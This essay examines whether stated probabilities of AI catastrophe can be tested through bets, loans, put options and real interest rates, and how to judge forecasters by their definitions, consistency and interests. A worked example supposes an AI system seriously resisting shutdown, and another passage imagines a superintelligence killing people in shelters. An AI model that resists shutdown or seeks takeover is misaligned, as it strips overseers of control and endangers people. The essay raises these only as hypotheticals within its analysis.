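A 10 percent credence in catastrophe by 2030, the figure in the headlines, justifies only about 2.7 percentage points of extra interest a year. Hubinger spread his 10 percent over ten years, which justifies about 1.1 points.

An ordinary fear of default can eliminate the range of terms that both sides would accept. Suppose an optimist is certain that the world will survive, wants a 2 percent return, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that bankruptcy, a quarrel or forgetfulness will keep the borrower from repaying. The optimist then also needs a promise of $120 to break even. If the chance of default is any higher, no terms suit both sides.

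Someone who sincerely gives doom a 10 percent chance should therefore turn down Caplan's offer of $100 now for $200 in four years, but so should someone who made up the figure for attention. A refusal is therefore almost no evidence of whether the forecaster is sincere. Someone who sincerely gives doom a 90 percent chance should be willing to promise more than five times what Caplan asks, so a refusal needs an explanation. They might have a cheaper loan available or dislike debt, but those reasons would have to explain why they turned down terms so much better than they should be willing to accept.

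The same goes for Caplan's taunt that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years. It has some force against someone who is nearly sure that the end is close, but less against someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and so sees a 90 percent chance of being alive when the debt comes due.

A refusal to bet is more informative when the horizon is shorter. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to AI stopping people from going about life normally within a year. A 20 percent chance of extinction would justify real interest of 27.5 percent on a one-year loan. But Shlegeris included enslavement, major wars and the release of bioweapons, and a debtor would survive some of these and might need money more than ever. His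 20 percent is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that he would not have to repay the loan.

### A test on people who were certain

In 2011 economists ran an experiment on the same principle as Caplan's design, after the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May. For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) went to one of his Bible studies in the two weeks before that date and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later. They made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who also expect a Judgment Day but set no date for it.

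The median Adventist would give up $5 now for $7 later. Of Camping's 23 followers, all but one preferred $5 now to any later sum on offer, up to $500, and the exception would wait for $200. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, turning down $500 implies that they were at least 98.6 percent confident in the prophecy. They chose in private, so they had little reason to exaggerate their belief in the prophecy, which proved false.

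The experiment could detect these beliefs because they were held with near certainty and concerned the next few weeks. A follower who gave the prophecy a 10 percent chance would have asked for about $7.80 instead of $7, a difference too small to detect in a group of 23. Augenblick and colleagues also avoided the problem of default by owing the later payment themselves, whereas in Caplan's version the believer owes it.

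### The trouble with collateral

The obvious protection against default is collateral, which the optimist can take if the pessimist doesn't pay. Colbourn offered a house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also looked into escrow, where a third party trusted by both sides holds the money until the bet is settled. He considered smart contracts too, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically, but these would have required a deposit much larger than the debt in case the currency's price fell.

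Even collateral that works tends to defeat the purpose of the bet, which is to give the pessimist money to spend before the world ends. To guarantee $200 in four years, a pessimist whose deposit earns 2 percent a year has to lock up about $185 today. The optimist pays only $100 in return, so the pessimist has $85 less to spend in the meantime. A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he would do better to donate his own money directly to PauseAI.

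This objection is a little weaker than it sounds. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought the chance of surviving was about half. Locking up that money therefore costs him little, and the same is true of a house he goes on using. But people with spare savings or a house can usually borrow from a bank at a lower rate, which removes the bet's financial appeal. Banks wouldn't lend to Colbourn because, unusually, he had assets but no stable income.

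Without collateral, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay, and the people with the most reason to accept the bet are the riskiest to lend to. Someone who is 90 percent sure of doom has little reason to save money for the due date. For this reason, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought Yudkowsky's creditworthiness depended partly on how devoted he was to his own thesis. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10 percent will probably keep saving and be able to repay, but can't justify paying much interest.

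Grilo dealt with this problem by betting with someone he trusted. He calculated that he needed only 60 percent of the promised sum to do as well as he would have in shares, and he expected to receive 90 percent, partly because Colbourn's motives were altruistic. Routing the payments through charities also made trust easier. But Colbourn had hoped to bet against someone who dismissed his fears entirely, and such a person has less reason to rely on Colbourn's reputation.

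### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that speculators trade tickets to a refuge, a shelter built to survive a disaster, instead of making loans. In *Refuge Markets* he argued that they need an asset that keeps its value until as near to the end as possible. If people came to think a disaster more likely in a given period, the price of a ticket for that period would rise.

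The price would also depend on interest rates, people's wealth, and whether buyers trusted the refuge to let them in. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson suggested correcting for some of this by measuring the price in tickets to an ordinary holiday resort. If people become richer, both kinds of ticket should become more expensive, while a growing fear of disaster should raise only the price of refuge tickets. This does not correct for doubts about whether the refuge would honour its tickets.

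This scheme works particularly badly for AI. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that the tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help and people have time to reach them. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone would presumably look in the shelters, so a forecaster who expected that would have no use for a ticket, and the price would not reflect their fear. The post suggests betting instead on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. Those bets could pay out while everyone is alive, but like reciprocal scoring, they reward people for predicting opinion.

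A worried forecaster could also bet that governments will adopt a strict safeguard, such as a ban on new data centres, because the forecaster would be more likely to live to spend the winnings if the ban passed. The odds the forecaster would accept depend on both the chance of a ban and the chance of surviving after it, and an observer couldn't separate the two.

### Betting on something nearer

The remaining option is to bet on a survivable event that has some connection with the catastrophe. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 in May 2025 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as revenue falling below a set level at two or more of three companies. The level for Anthropic was $400 million a year. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and Marcus, who had bet against a crash, asked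 Remmelt for payment. The result was clear within a year, but believers in safe AI and believers in doom would both have expected it.

A bet agreed in August 2026 is closer to the dispute about catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other that AI would soon cause explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Output per person normally grows about 2 percent a year. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so someone who cares only about the expected payout should back explosive growth if they give it more than a 20 percent chance.

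The negotiations are a good example of how well betting can work. MacAskill and Moll settled the main terms in public in about two days, and closed a loophole that would have let an ordinary recovery from a recession count as explosive growth. They rely on their reputations instead of collateral or escrow. Since neither side is borrowing, the odds can be interpreted without working out an interest rate.

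Explosive growth would be strong evidence that AI can transform the economy quickly, which many forecasts of catastrophe assume, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI. If MacAskill's side won, someone who shared the median LEAP expert's view of rapid progress would raise their forecast of a global catastrophe by 2100 to 10 percent. Someone who thought rapid progress far more dangerous might raise theirs to 90 percent, and the growth figures could not show which of them was right.

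Fear of catastrophe also distorts the odds that people will accept in bets on explosive growth. A forecaster might give explosive growth a 30 percent chance but think that in half of those cases AI will kill everyone before the bet pays out. On MacAskill's terms, this person has a 15 percent chance of collecting $40,000 and a 70 percent chance of paying $10,000, an expected loss of $1,000. They should refuse the bet, even though they think explosive growth is more likely than the 20 percent implied by the odds.

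Even a disaster could raise the measure used in the bet. MacAskill and Moll agreed to divide output by the number of human beings, so that nobody could count AI systems as people. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans while machines kept total output unchanged, output per person would rise by 11 percent, most of the increase MacAskill's side needs to win.

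## Whether worried forecasters should be able to profit in financial markets

Private bets about AI are hard to arrange because each side has to find an opponent and trust them to pay. Financial markets avoid most of these problems, and anyone with a brokerage account can use them. Since 2023, Tyler Cowen has asked why people who fear an AI catastrophe don't make trades based on that fear. He suspects many of them don't really believe in the danger.

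### Cowen's argument

Cowen advises buying put options. A put option is a contract that pays its holder if the price of an asset falls below a set level before a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and $1 buys the right to sell it at 70 within the next year. If the index falls to 40, the holder can buy at 40 and sell at 70, which brings in $30. If it stays above 70 all year, the holder loses the $1. Traders call a put like this "far out of the money" because the set level is far below the current price. It is cheap because crashes that large are rare.

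In an August 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen argued that people who sincerely worry about AI catastrophe should own far out-of-the-money puts. Most routes to catastrophe, he argues, pass through a period of visible trouble, when share prices would fall and people could still collect their winnings. Since these puts cost little, a worrier can spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, keep the rest of their savings in shares, and regard the money as a mistaken insurance policy if nothing happens. Cowen says that few worriers, if any, own such puts, though he gives no figures. He suggests that "deep down" they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

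### Replies from the worried

Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that betting on a fall would be "a terrible idea" because his median expectation was for AI to boost the economy enormously. The tail risk, for Chivers, was that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. The first objection is easy to answer, because an investor can own shares for the likely boom and a few puts for a crash. The second is stronger. Someone who thinks the only possible futures are a boom and sudden extinction has no reason to own a put, even if they are 99 percent sure of extinction, because it would not pay out in either case.

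Cowen discussed this view in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). A critic on Twitter had told him that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry. Cowen pointed out that the critic was already a worried human. He finds it absurd to claim that you can see the danger now but that traders won't notice it as evidence accumulates. Rohit Krishnan had similarly argued on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, that people who refuse to trade must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince anyone else in time. But Krishnan partly changed his mind as he wrote, concluding that someone who expects no warning at all has no bet available, though he called that belief unfalsifiable.

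Cowen's reply works well against the claim that nobody will notice anything, but his argument also depends on prices falling once people notice. Public alarm does not always lower prices. On 25 September 2026, more than two weeks after Coxon's post, Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* described share indexes as soaring, partly because of optimism about AI. Cowen could fairly answer that a viral warning is not a calamity. Still, an AI system that is dangerous because it is very capable may also be very profitable until shortly before it does any harm. A blogger who worked through Cowen's challenge described a stranger possibility, in which AI systems run most companies and trade with one another, so share prices keep rising while life gets worse for people.

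Other worriers say they have already put money behind their views. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he made a profit doing so. Some recommended out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a lot. On his account, the worriers believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. In financial terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. He admitted that it was "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their trades looked so much like the optimists' trades.

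Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as evidence, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. This is a good objection for Nvidia shares but a poor one for call options, whose buyers lose everything they paid if the boom doesn't come. Buying calls is decent evidence that someone sincerely expects AI to be powerful, but not that they expect it to be deadly, since an optimist would buy the same calls.

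The podcaster Rob Wiblin collected more practical objections, including that worriers don't know which shares would fall or when. Cowen replied that if the choice of shares matters so much, the danger can't be very systemic. Buying a put option on a whole index would also avoid having to pick shares. On timing, he said nobody needs a ten-year option, because a worrier can buy a new one each year. That is true, but the cost of the yearly purchases adds up. The same blogger looked at a fund that holds futures on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. It had lost about 90 percent of its value in roughly five years. Even the COVID crash only brought it back to where it had been about three and a half years earlier.

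A trader who buys a put can lose no more than its price. Krishnan worried about traders who bet on a fall in other ways, such as selling borrowed shares, because a long enough boom can bankrupt them before the crash.

### What a put is worth to someone who says 10 percent

How much a worrier gives up by not buying puts depends on what the puts pay and how likely a crash is. As an illustration, suppose that a one-year put pays 30 times its cost in a crash, as with the index that falls from 100 to 40, and nothing otherwise. The buyer breaks even if the chance of a crash is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, a year. Suppose also that this is the true chance of an ordinary crash, caused by a recession or a financial panic.

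Now suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance over ten years and thinks that a crash would come first in half of those cases, early enough to collect on puts. This adds 5 percentage points over the decade, or about 0.5 points a year, to the buyer's estimate of the chance of a crash, for a total of about 3.8 percent a year. Each $1 spent on puts then returns 0.038 × 30, or about $1.15, on average. On $5,000 a year, the expected profit is about $750.

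That advantage is real but small and fragile. Sellers of options usually charge more than the fair price because they risk a large loss at the worst possible time. If their markup reduces the payout in a crash from 30 times the cost of the put to 26, the advantage disappears. The buyer also has about a 68 percent chance of going ten years without a crash and losing all $50,000. Cowen notes that a buyer who pays out of savings and then dies suddenly won't have consumed any less. The puts therefore cost that buyer nothing if everyone dies, but it is much more likely that the buyer will be alive in 2036 and $50,000 poorer.

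Cowen's comparison with insurance is his best answer, because people sensibly buy insurance that loses money on average. But this policy would mostly cover ordinary crashes, which an optimist has almost as much reason to insure against. The worrier's extra reason is the 0.5 points, and if extinction follows the crash within months, there is little time to spend the payout. The payout would be more valuable to someone who planned to donate it to efforts to prevent the catastrophe, since it would arrive when those efforts were most urgent.

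The picture is different for someone with a much higher credence.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Share of cases with a crash first | Yearly chance of a crash | Average return on $1 of puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3.3% | $1.00 |
| 10% | None | 3.3% | $1.00 |
| 10% | Half | 3.8% | $1.15 |
| 10% | All | 4.3% | $1.30 |
| 90% | Half | 7.8% | $2.35 |

To judge a forecaster's sincerity from their portfolio, an observer therefore has to know what the forecaster expects to happen before the catastrophe. If someone gives catastrophe a 90 percent chance and predicts years of worsening public disasters first, owning no put options is a reason to question their sincerity. At 10 percent, whether someone owns puts is almost no evidence either way. Suppose that 6 percent of those who sincerely hold that credence own puts, compared with 4 percent of those who made the number up. Learning that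 a forecaster owns none should then multiply the odds of sincerity by 94/96, which barely changes them. Learning that they own some should multiply the odds by 1.5, which is still weak evidence, because many people buy puts for fear of an ordinary crash.

### Doom, growth and interest rates

Puts test individual forecasters, but at the start of 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates to test the forecasts themselves. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, because in both cases people would have less reason to save. People who expect to die soon have little use for savings, and an extra dollar means little to people who will soon be far richer. With less money available to lend, borrowers would have to pay more for it.

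Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The remaining term, *ρ*, is how much people discount the future. It includes both ordinary impatience, which can be written as *δ*, and the yearly chance of death. To bring out the risk of extinction, imagine someone who lends $1 for a year. They get back 1 + *r*, but can use it only if humanity survives, which has the probability 1 − *h*, where *h* is the hazard rate. They are willing to lend if

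(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) = (1 + *δ*)(1 + *g*)^*σ*,

which for small numbers is roughly *r* = *δ* + *h* + *σg*.

If impatience is 1 percent, *σ* is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody fears extinction, the real rate is about 3 percent. Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years would add about 1.1 points, the same as it would add to a private loan. An AI boom with 30 percent growth a year would raise the rate to about 31 percent if everyone were certain of it. In the most extreme case Chow and colleagues describe, everyone expects no growth and a 50 percent chance of extinction within a year. Otherwise patient lenders would then want $20 back for every $10 they lent.

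The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and it had been below zero that March. Chow and colleagues calculated what it would have been if investors had accepted a well-known forecast of transformative AI, which gave a 2 percent chance of its arrival each year until 2030 and 3 to 4 percent a year after that. They assumed that such AI had a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and an 85 percent chance of bringing 30 percent growth. Their model gave a rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never arrived. Even the 2.8 percent is well above the actual rate, so they give more weight to the gap of about 3 points. With a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years, the gap would have been 13 points.

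They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. Anyone who believed investors were wrong could borrow cheaply, or sell long-term government bonds short, which pays when interest rates rise and bond prices fall. At least one prominent worrier, Christiano, had written publicly that he was, or had been, short 30-year bonds.

The direct evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on interest rates and the risk of human extinction. They also noted that the prospect of a disaster people would survive probably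 lowers real rates, because people save more to prepare for it. So fear of extinction and fear of a survivable global catastrophe could push real rates in opposite directions.

In their model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0 to 100 percent increased the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The rate depends heavily on when such AI arrives but hardly at all on whether it kills everyone, because money in the distant future is worth little in either case. Even if investors were perfectly informed, an observer could not use this rate to tell whether a boom or extinction was coming.

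### Who gets paid

Yudkowsky replied that market prices are even weaker evidence about extinction than this. A trader who spots a mistake in today's prices makes money when other investors come to agree. They can do so after a pandemic or a bankruptcy, when everyone can see what happened, but nobody would be left to agree after human extinction. The trader therefore profits only if most other investors become convinced of the danger while there is still time to trade. Even someone who knew that the world would end in 2030 could not count on that, so they would have good reason to stop saving for retirement but no reliable way to profit from shorting bonds.

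He described the choice facing a professional bond trader who has heard the arguments for doom. A trader who bets on doom will die before collecting a bonus if the arguments are right, and will be embarrassed and may lose their job if the arguments are wrong. So the trader doesn't bet, and the price stays the same. On this view, traders are forecasting at most that people in 2030 won't all agree that AI has killed everyone, which would be true even if it had, because nobody would be alive to agree.

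Yudkowsky accepted that investors can overlook a danger that later becomes obvious, and that put options can then pay well. The computer engineer Wei Dai reported large profits from betting on a fall before the COVID crash. But he only had to predict that investors would soon be frightened, which is much easier than predicting interest rates. Few people foresaw that share prices would fall steeply in 2020 and then rise even more steeply.

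Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before prices can adjust, but that anyone who relies on this must expect an extremely fast takeover and also doubt that investors would see it coming. They added that borrowing doesn't depend on convincing anyone else. Someone who expects doom can spend the loan now whether or not prices ever change. They do need a lender who offers good terms, and Colbourn had difficulty finding one.

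Yudkowsky's reply also does not answer the argument about growth. Investors who expect a boom also expect to live to collect their gains, so they have the usual reason to trade on their forecast. The low rates of early 2023 were therefore reasonable evidence that most investors did not expect explosive growth soon. They were also some evidence against forecasts of early doom, since most of those forecasts assume AI that could transform the economy. They have almost no bearing on how dangerous such AI would be.

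### Real rates in 2026

Rates have since risen a good deal. On 20 August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year equivalent had reached 2.438 percent in July, the highest at auction since October 2008 (Enna, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026).

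Later figures are for ordinary bonds, whose yields also include expected inflation. The yield on 30-year bonds was 5.216 percent at a sale on 13 August, when the real yield was about 3 percent. It was 5.403 percent on 3 December, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026). If investors' expectations of inflation changed little between those dates, the real yield in early December was about 3.2 percent.

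Anyone who followed the advice to short long-term inflation-protected bonds at the end of 2022 has probably done well. The fund that Chow and colleagues suggested shorting loses roughly 20 percent of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. Rates rose about 1.4 points up to August, which would have cut the fund's price by around 28 percent, ignoring interest.

The 1.4 points could reflect fear of extinction, expectations of faster growth, or neither, so they aren't clear evidence that investors now take AI catastrophe seriously. If they came entirely from fear of extinction, the implied hazard rate would be 1.4 percent a year, or about 13 percent over a decade, which is close to what Hubinger said. But if *σ* is 1, they could equally mean that investors expect consumption to grow 1.4 points faster each year.

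Analysts gave more ordinary reasons for the rise in yields. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* pointed to heavy borrowing by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was also running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP. Ritchie (2026), in *Costliest U.S. bond sale since 2001 is investor warning to Bessent*, emphasised the deficit, while Mint emphasised the Federal Reserve's first rate increase in three years. Business Standard's *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* added that investors had raised their growth forecasts because of spending on AI. So AI is probably part of the explanation, but mainly because companies need money to build data centres now.

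### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate the effect of AI on yields from that of deficits and wars is to track yields around the dates of AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with other dates, dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for other economic news, and the direction of the result stayed the same.

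This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. If faster progress made investors expect either a boom or extinction, yields should have risen. On a simple version of the Ramsey rule with *σ* equal to 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. The second reading would mean that investors feel safer, or less hopeful of abundance, each time a more capable model appears. If those changes had lasted and added up over all 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by almost 3 percentage points, so it must have started at no less than about 3 percent. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the simple rule leaves out something important.

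Several economists have proposed reasons why AI might lower interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may enrich people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to become poorer. Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to improve the government's finances and therefore see its bonds as safer. But a year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result, with the expectation of transformative AI raising rates before the AI arrives. Since one economist can get either result by changing the model, a rise or fall in yields is weak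 evidence about AI.

Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that long-term yields fall after closed models are released but rise after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These changes could partly cancel out, so a small overall change in yields doesn't show that investors are ignoring AI.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same falls in yields. When the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean towards yes, because yields on bonds with no direct connection to AI would hardly move if investors thought AI was unimportant. This is a reasonable case that investors think AI matters, but not that they expect it to kill them.

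The paper also uses some short algebra to show a limit on what any market could reveal about extinction. A payment due after everyone is dead is worth nothing to investors. Suppose one asset will pay $1 in ten years and another will pay $2 on the same day. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before then, both prices drop by 10 percent and the second asset still costs twice as much as the first. The same is true of a put and a bond that pay on the same date, so the price of one relative to the other depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. Fear of extinction can show up only in the general level of interest rates, which also depends on growth, government borrowing and everything else that makes people save or spend.

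## Judging a forecaster by definitions, reasons, consistency and interests

Past accuracy, bets and market prices give little help in deciding whether to believe someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance. But long before the forecast's date arrives, a reader can check whether it defines the event clearly, whether the forecaster has given reasons that others can check and named something that would change the number, and whether the forecaster's various numbers are consistent with each other. These tests show how careful the forecaster has been, but a forecast can pass all of them and still be badly wrong.

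### Definitions and reasons

Amodei's best-known figure doesn't refer to a clearly defined event. At a conference run by Axios, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would go "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse. He gave no date. If AI helped bring down one government in 2040 and did only good afterwards, people could disagree about whether the event he forecast had happened.

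Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors defined a smaller disaster much more exactly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, they define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, which are thresholds some AI laws already use. But Casper gave no probability, and said only that there were credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

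Definitions can also be too precise. Carlsmith warned that defining one of his six steps too precisely could exclude some of the scenarios that worry people, and he admitted his own wording was too loose for a prediction market. But he set a deadline of 2070, partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor care most about a forecaster's reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Everyone would ask for the evidence, and they think people should also ask for it when the forecast is about AI. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 persuasion tournament for including such explanations. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers'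 combined numbers.

Explanations let other people find mistakes. Bates set out each step of the calculation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the contest entry that arrived at 1.6 percent, so readers could see how much the result depended on the choice of average. But good reasons rarely support only one number. Someone could accept everything Carlsmith wrote about the difficulty of controlling AI and still choose 20 percent for a step where he chose 40.

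### What would change the number

Carlsmith wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his steps was false, so readers can look for evidence against each step. For example, he thought companies might be able to do most tasks with collections of specialised systems that don't make plans of their own. If companies did this, his second step would fail.

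A forecaster who names a warning sign should also say how their estimate would change if it didn't appear. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, but would raise it to 25 percent if an AI system seriously resisted shutdown within two years, which they think is 30 percent likely. If that doesn't happen, they should drop to about 3.6 percent, because 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 3.6 is about 10. If they would stay at 10 percent, their estimate today should already be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10, or 14.5 percent.

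Readers can also check a forecaster's past revisions. A coherent forecaster who starts at 5 percent has at most a 50 percent chance of ever reaching 10 percent and a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 50, because the limit is the starting figure divided by the higher one. The size of Carlsmith's move from 5 percent to more than 10 is therefore unremarkable, but he did not explain the changes to his steps.

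Forecasters may also need to explain why they haven't revised a number. Someone who in September 2026 gave extinction a 10 percent chance by September 2036, with the same risk every year, should give it about 5 percent in September 2031 if nothing else has changed. If they still say 10 percent by 2036, they now think the yearly risk is about twice what they first said, and they should be able to explain why. Repeating "10 percent within the next ten years" in 2031 would be a new forecast, with a deadline of 2041.

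### Numbers that have to fit together

The chance of extinction by 2030 can't exceed the chance by 2036, because if humanity is extinct by the first date, it is also extinct by the second. The two are equal only if there is no chance of extinction in between. A reader who accepted both the shortened headline and a ten-year risk of exactly 10 percent would have to believe there is no risk between 2030 and 2036.

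Extinction also can't be likelier than the death of a tenth of humanity, and dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. Someone who held both of the tournament superforecasters' medians for AI, 0.38 percent for extinction and 2.13 percent for catastrophe, would put that chance at about 18 percent. The AI experts' figures, 3 and 12 percent, imply 25 percent. So the two groups seem to disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

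Definitions can create exceptions to this rule. The tournament set a five-year limit on catastrophes, so a slow extinction caused by falling births might not have counted as one. A forecaster who expected such an extinction could give extinction the higher figure without contradiction.

The overall chance of an event must also lie between its chance if a condition holds and its chance if the condition doesn't. Hubinger's overall figure is more than 10 percent, while TMZ attributed to Coxon a figure of 10 percent if companies "don't get things in check". A reader who accepted both would have to believe that extinction is more likely if companies *do* get things in check. Neither man has contradicted himself, because the figures come from different people.

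The same rule limits how likely someone can think the condition is. The superforecasters' later medians for AI extinction were 0.225 percent overall and 1 percent if AGI or something similar arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could give that arrival at most a 22.5 percent chance, because 22.5 percent of 1 percent is already 0.225 percent. Anyone who thinks it is likelier than that has to change one of the other two numbers.

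Very low figures imply strong beliefs too. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015 percent. They didn't offer that as an estimate of the risk, but anyone who did, and who also thought superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of arriving in the same period, would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure that humanity would survive it.

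When two numbers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2036 could remove the conflict by lowering the first number or raising the second.

### Who comes to hold which view

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people who estimate AI risk are not a neutral sample. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might also do terrible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI safety researchers as an insular group in which a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting.

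Carlsmith tried to allow for the worries of his own circle, which he called "heavily selected" for concern. He added in a footnote that the same was true of him, because he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk.

This kind of selection can shift a group's average estimate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 computer scientists look into AI risk, and half put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and half at 10 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. If 40 of the more worried half and 10 of the less worried half then go into AI safety, the average in that field is 8.2 percent. If 10 of the more worried and 40 of the less worried go to work on AI products, the average there is 2.8 percent. A journalist who surveyed either group would be misled about the views of the original 200.

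Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside. Their main justification is that people who want governments to restrict freedom must defend the high estimates behind those restrictions. This is a sensible rule for making laws, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. To judge that, a reader has to consider the pressures in both directions.

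AI companies are under pressure to play down the risk because they need customers, investors and permission to build data centres. According to Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului*, Amodei has compared an AI industry that keeps quiet to tobacco and opioid companies that knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. In a thread quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Nobody outside those conversations can check this, but if it's true, public statements from AI companies understate how worried their leaders are.

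People outside the companies also have reasons to dismiss the risk. Talk of extinction sounds like science fiction, and a scientist who takes it seriously may lose colleagues' respect. Even Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

### Warnings as a sales pitch

Many critics think the warnings are good for business. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College and has studied more than 70 AI commercials, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that the warnings amount to a demand for unprecedented investment and distract from the damage AI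 is already doing.

Serazio accepts that the risks can be real even if the warnings are also advertising, "intentional or not". His claim is about the warnings' effect, which is easier to defend than a claim about motives. In the 2026 preface to their essay on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead anyone.

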